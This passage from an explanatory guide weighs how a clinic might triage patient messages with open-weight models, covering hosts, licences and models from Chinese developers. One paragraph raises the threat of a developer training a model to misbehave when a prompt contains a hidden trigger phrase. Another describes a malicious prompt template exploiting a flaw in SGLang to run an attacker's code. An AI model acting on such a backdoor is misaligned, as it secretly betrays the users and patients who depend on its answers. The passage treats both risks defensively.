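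The clinic still sends Marta's message to another company. A small regional host may have fewer security staff than Microsoft or Google, and it may rent its machines from one of them. The clinic can learn from the label "Hosted in Frankfurt" where the computer is, but not who owns it or who can log in. The clinic should ask about all three, and check whether the support staff work in Europe too.

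### An open model behind another company's API

A company that hosts an open model receives the customer's text, just as OpenAI or Anthropic would. The customer can't tell from the model's name how the host will handle that text. According to Morgan, some hosts charge less in return for the right to train on customers' text, others store nothing, and many promise not to train on the text but keep it for some days.

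Service can also differ between hosts offering the same model. Li and colleagues compared hosts of open-weight models using requests, price lists and tests from the last three months of 2025. For popular models, most hosts charged within 5% of the official price, but they differed much more in speed and in the length of text they accepted. At some hosts, fewer than 0.3% of requests had slow responses, while at others the share approached 5%.

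Some hosts reported failed requests with a code that means "success" and an empty answer, which could be dangerous for the clinic. If the clinic's software treated every answer other than "urgent" as "not urgent", a failed request would put Marta's message at the bottom of the pile. The software should accept only the two exact labels and send the message to a nurse if it gets any other answer.

A host may also compress the model, train it further or add its own instructions without changing the name. Li and colleagues did not test whether hosts had done so, and warn that a matching name does not prove the parameters match. The clinic can run its labelled test messages on the host's version before relying on it, and again every few months.

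Most of the study's authors work for a company that runs a routing service, which sends each request to whichever host best suits it. They acknowledge this conflict of interest. They report that routing cut the cost of the Qwen3-32B requests by 38%, but they did not check whether the cheaper answers were as good. Routing would save only a few dollars on 10,000 messages, and the clinic would need acceptable privacy terms from every host the router might choose.

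### Licences

An open-weight model's licence may limit what the clinic can do with the model. Few well-known models meet the definition of open source in Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026), which requires the training data and code as well as the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable releases and found that none came with the full account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Without that account, the clinic can test how a model behaves but cannot check what the developer trained it on.

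The Apache 2.0 licence, which covers gpt-oss-120b, allows almost any use, including commercial use. Other licences are more restrictive. Meta's terms for Llama 4 do not grant the licence to companies based in the European Union, because these models can process images as well as text. A clinic there could still download Llama 4, but would have no right to use it to sort its messages. Llama 3.3 handles only text and does not have this restriction.

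The clinic should keep a copy of the licence with the model, since a developer may publish its next version under different terms. A law could also restrict future releases, although Mozilla reports that policymakers in Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A model already on the clinic's disk would keep working, whereas a provider can withdraw a hosted one.

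### Models from China

Many of the best open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi, come from Chinese companies. Whether text sent to one of these models ends up in China depends on who runs the model, but some organisations refuse to use them because they fear that it will.

If the clinic uses DeepSeek's own app or API, Marta's message goes to a company in China. The European Commission has made no adequacy decision for China, so the clinic would have to show that the message would be properly protected there even though the authorities can demand data. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection authority reported DeepSeek's apps to Apple and Google as unlawful because of these transfers. Its complaint was about the service, not the downloadable model.

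If the clinic downloads the model and runs it on its own machine, DeepSeek receives nothing. The model's parameters are a table of numbers and cannot open a network connection. Only the surrounding software could do that, and the clinic can choose software from another country or disconnect the machine from the network. Marta's privacy would be at greater risk if the clinic used an American open model on a Chinese company's servers.

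A model file can be a security risk, whatever country it comes from. Besides the parameters, it may contain a template for arranging prompts. Ibrahim and colleagues list a flaw in SGLang, another program for running models, that let a malicious template run an attacker's code. But in their own tests, llama.cpp rejected every damaged or manipulated file in more than 12 million attempts. The clinic should download models from the developer's official page and compare the file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, with the published one.

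A harder worry is that a developer could train a model to misbehave when a prompt contains a particular phrase. Nobody can reliably rule this out by examining the parameters, and tests will miss it unless they happen to include the phrase. For the clinic, the worst result would be a wrong label, because its software accepts only two labels and the model has no access to other systems. The possible damage is much greater for an organisation that lets a model write code or send emails.

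Chinese models may also avoid, or give slanted answers on, subjects that are politically sensitive in China. This is unlikely to affect a question about a swollen calf, but it could distort a researcher's results if they use a Chinese model to sort interviews with Uyghur refugees. That researcher, or an organisation whose funders forbid Chinese software, can choose an open model from another country, such as gpt-oss-120b or Amazon's Ergo.
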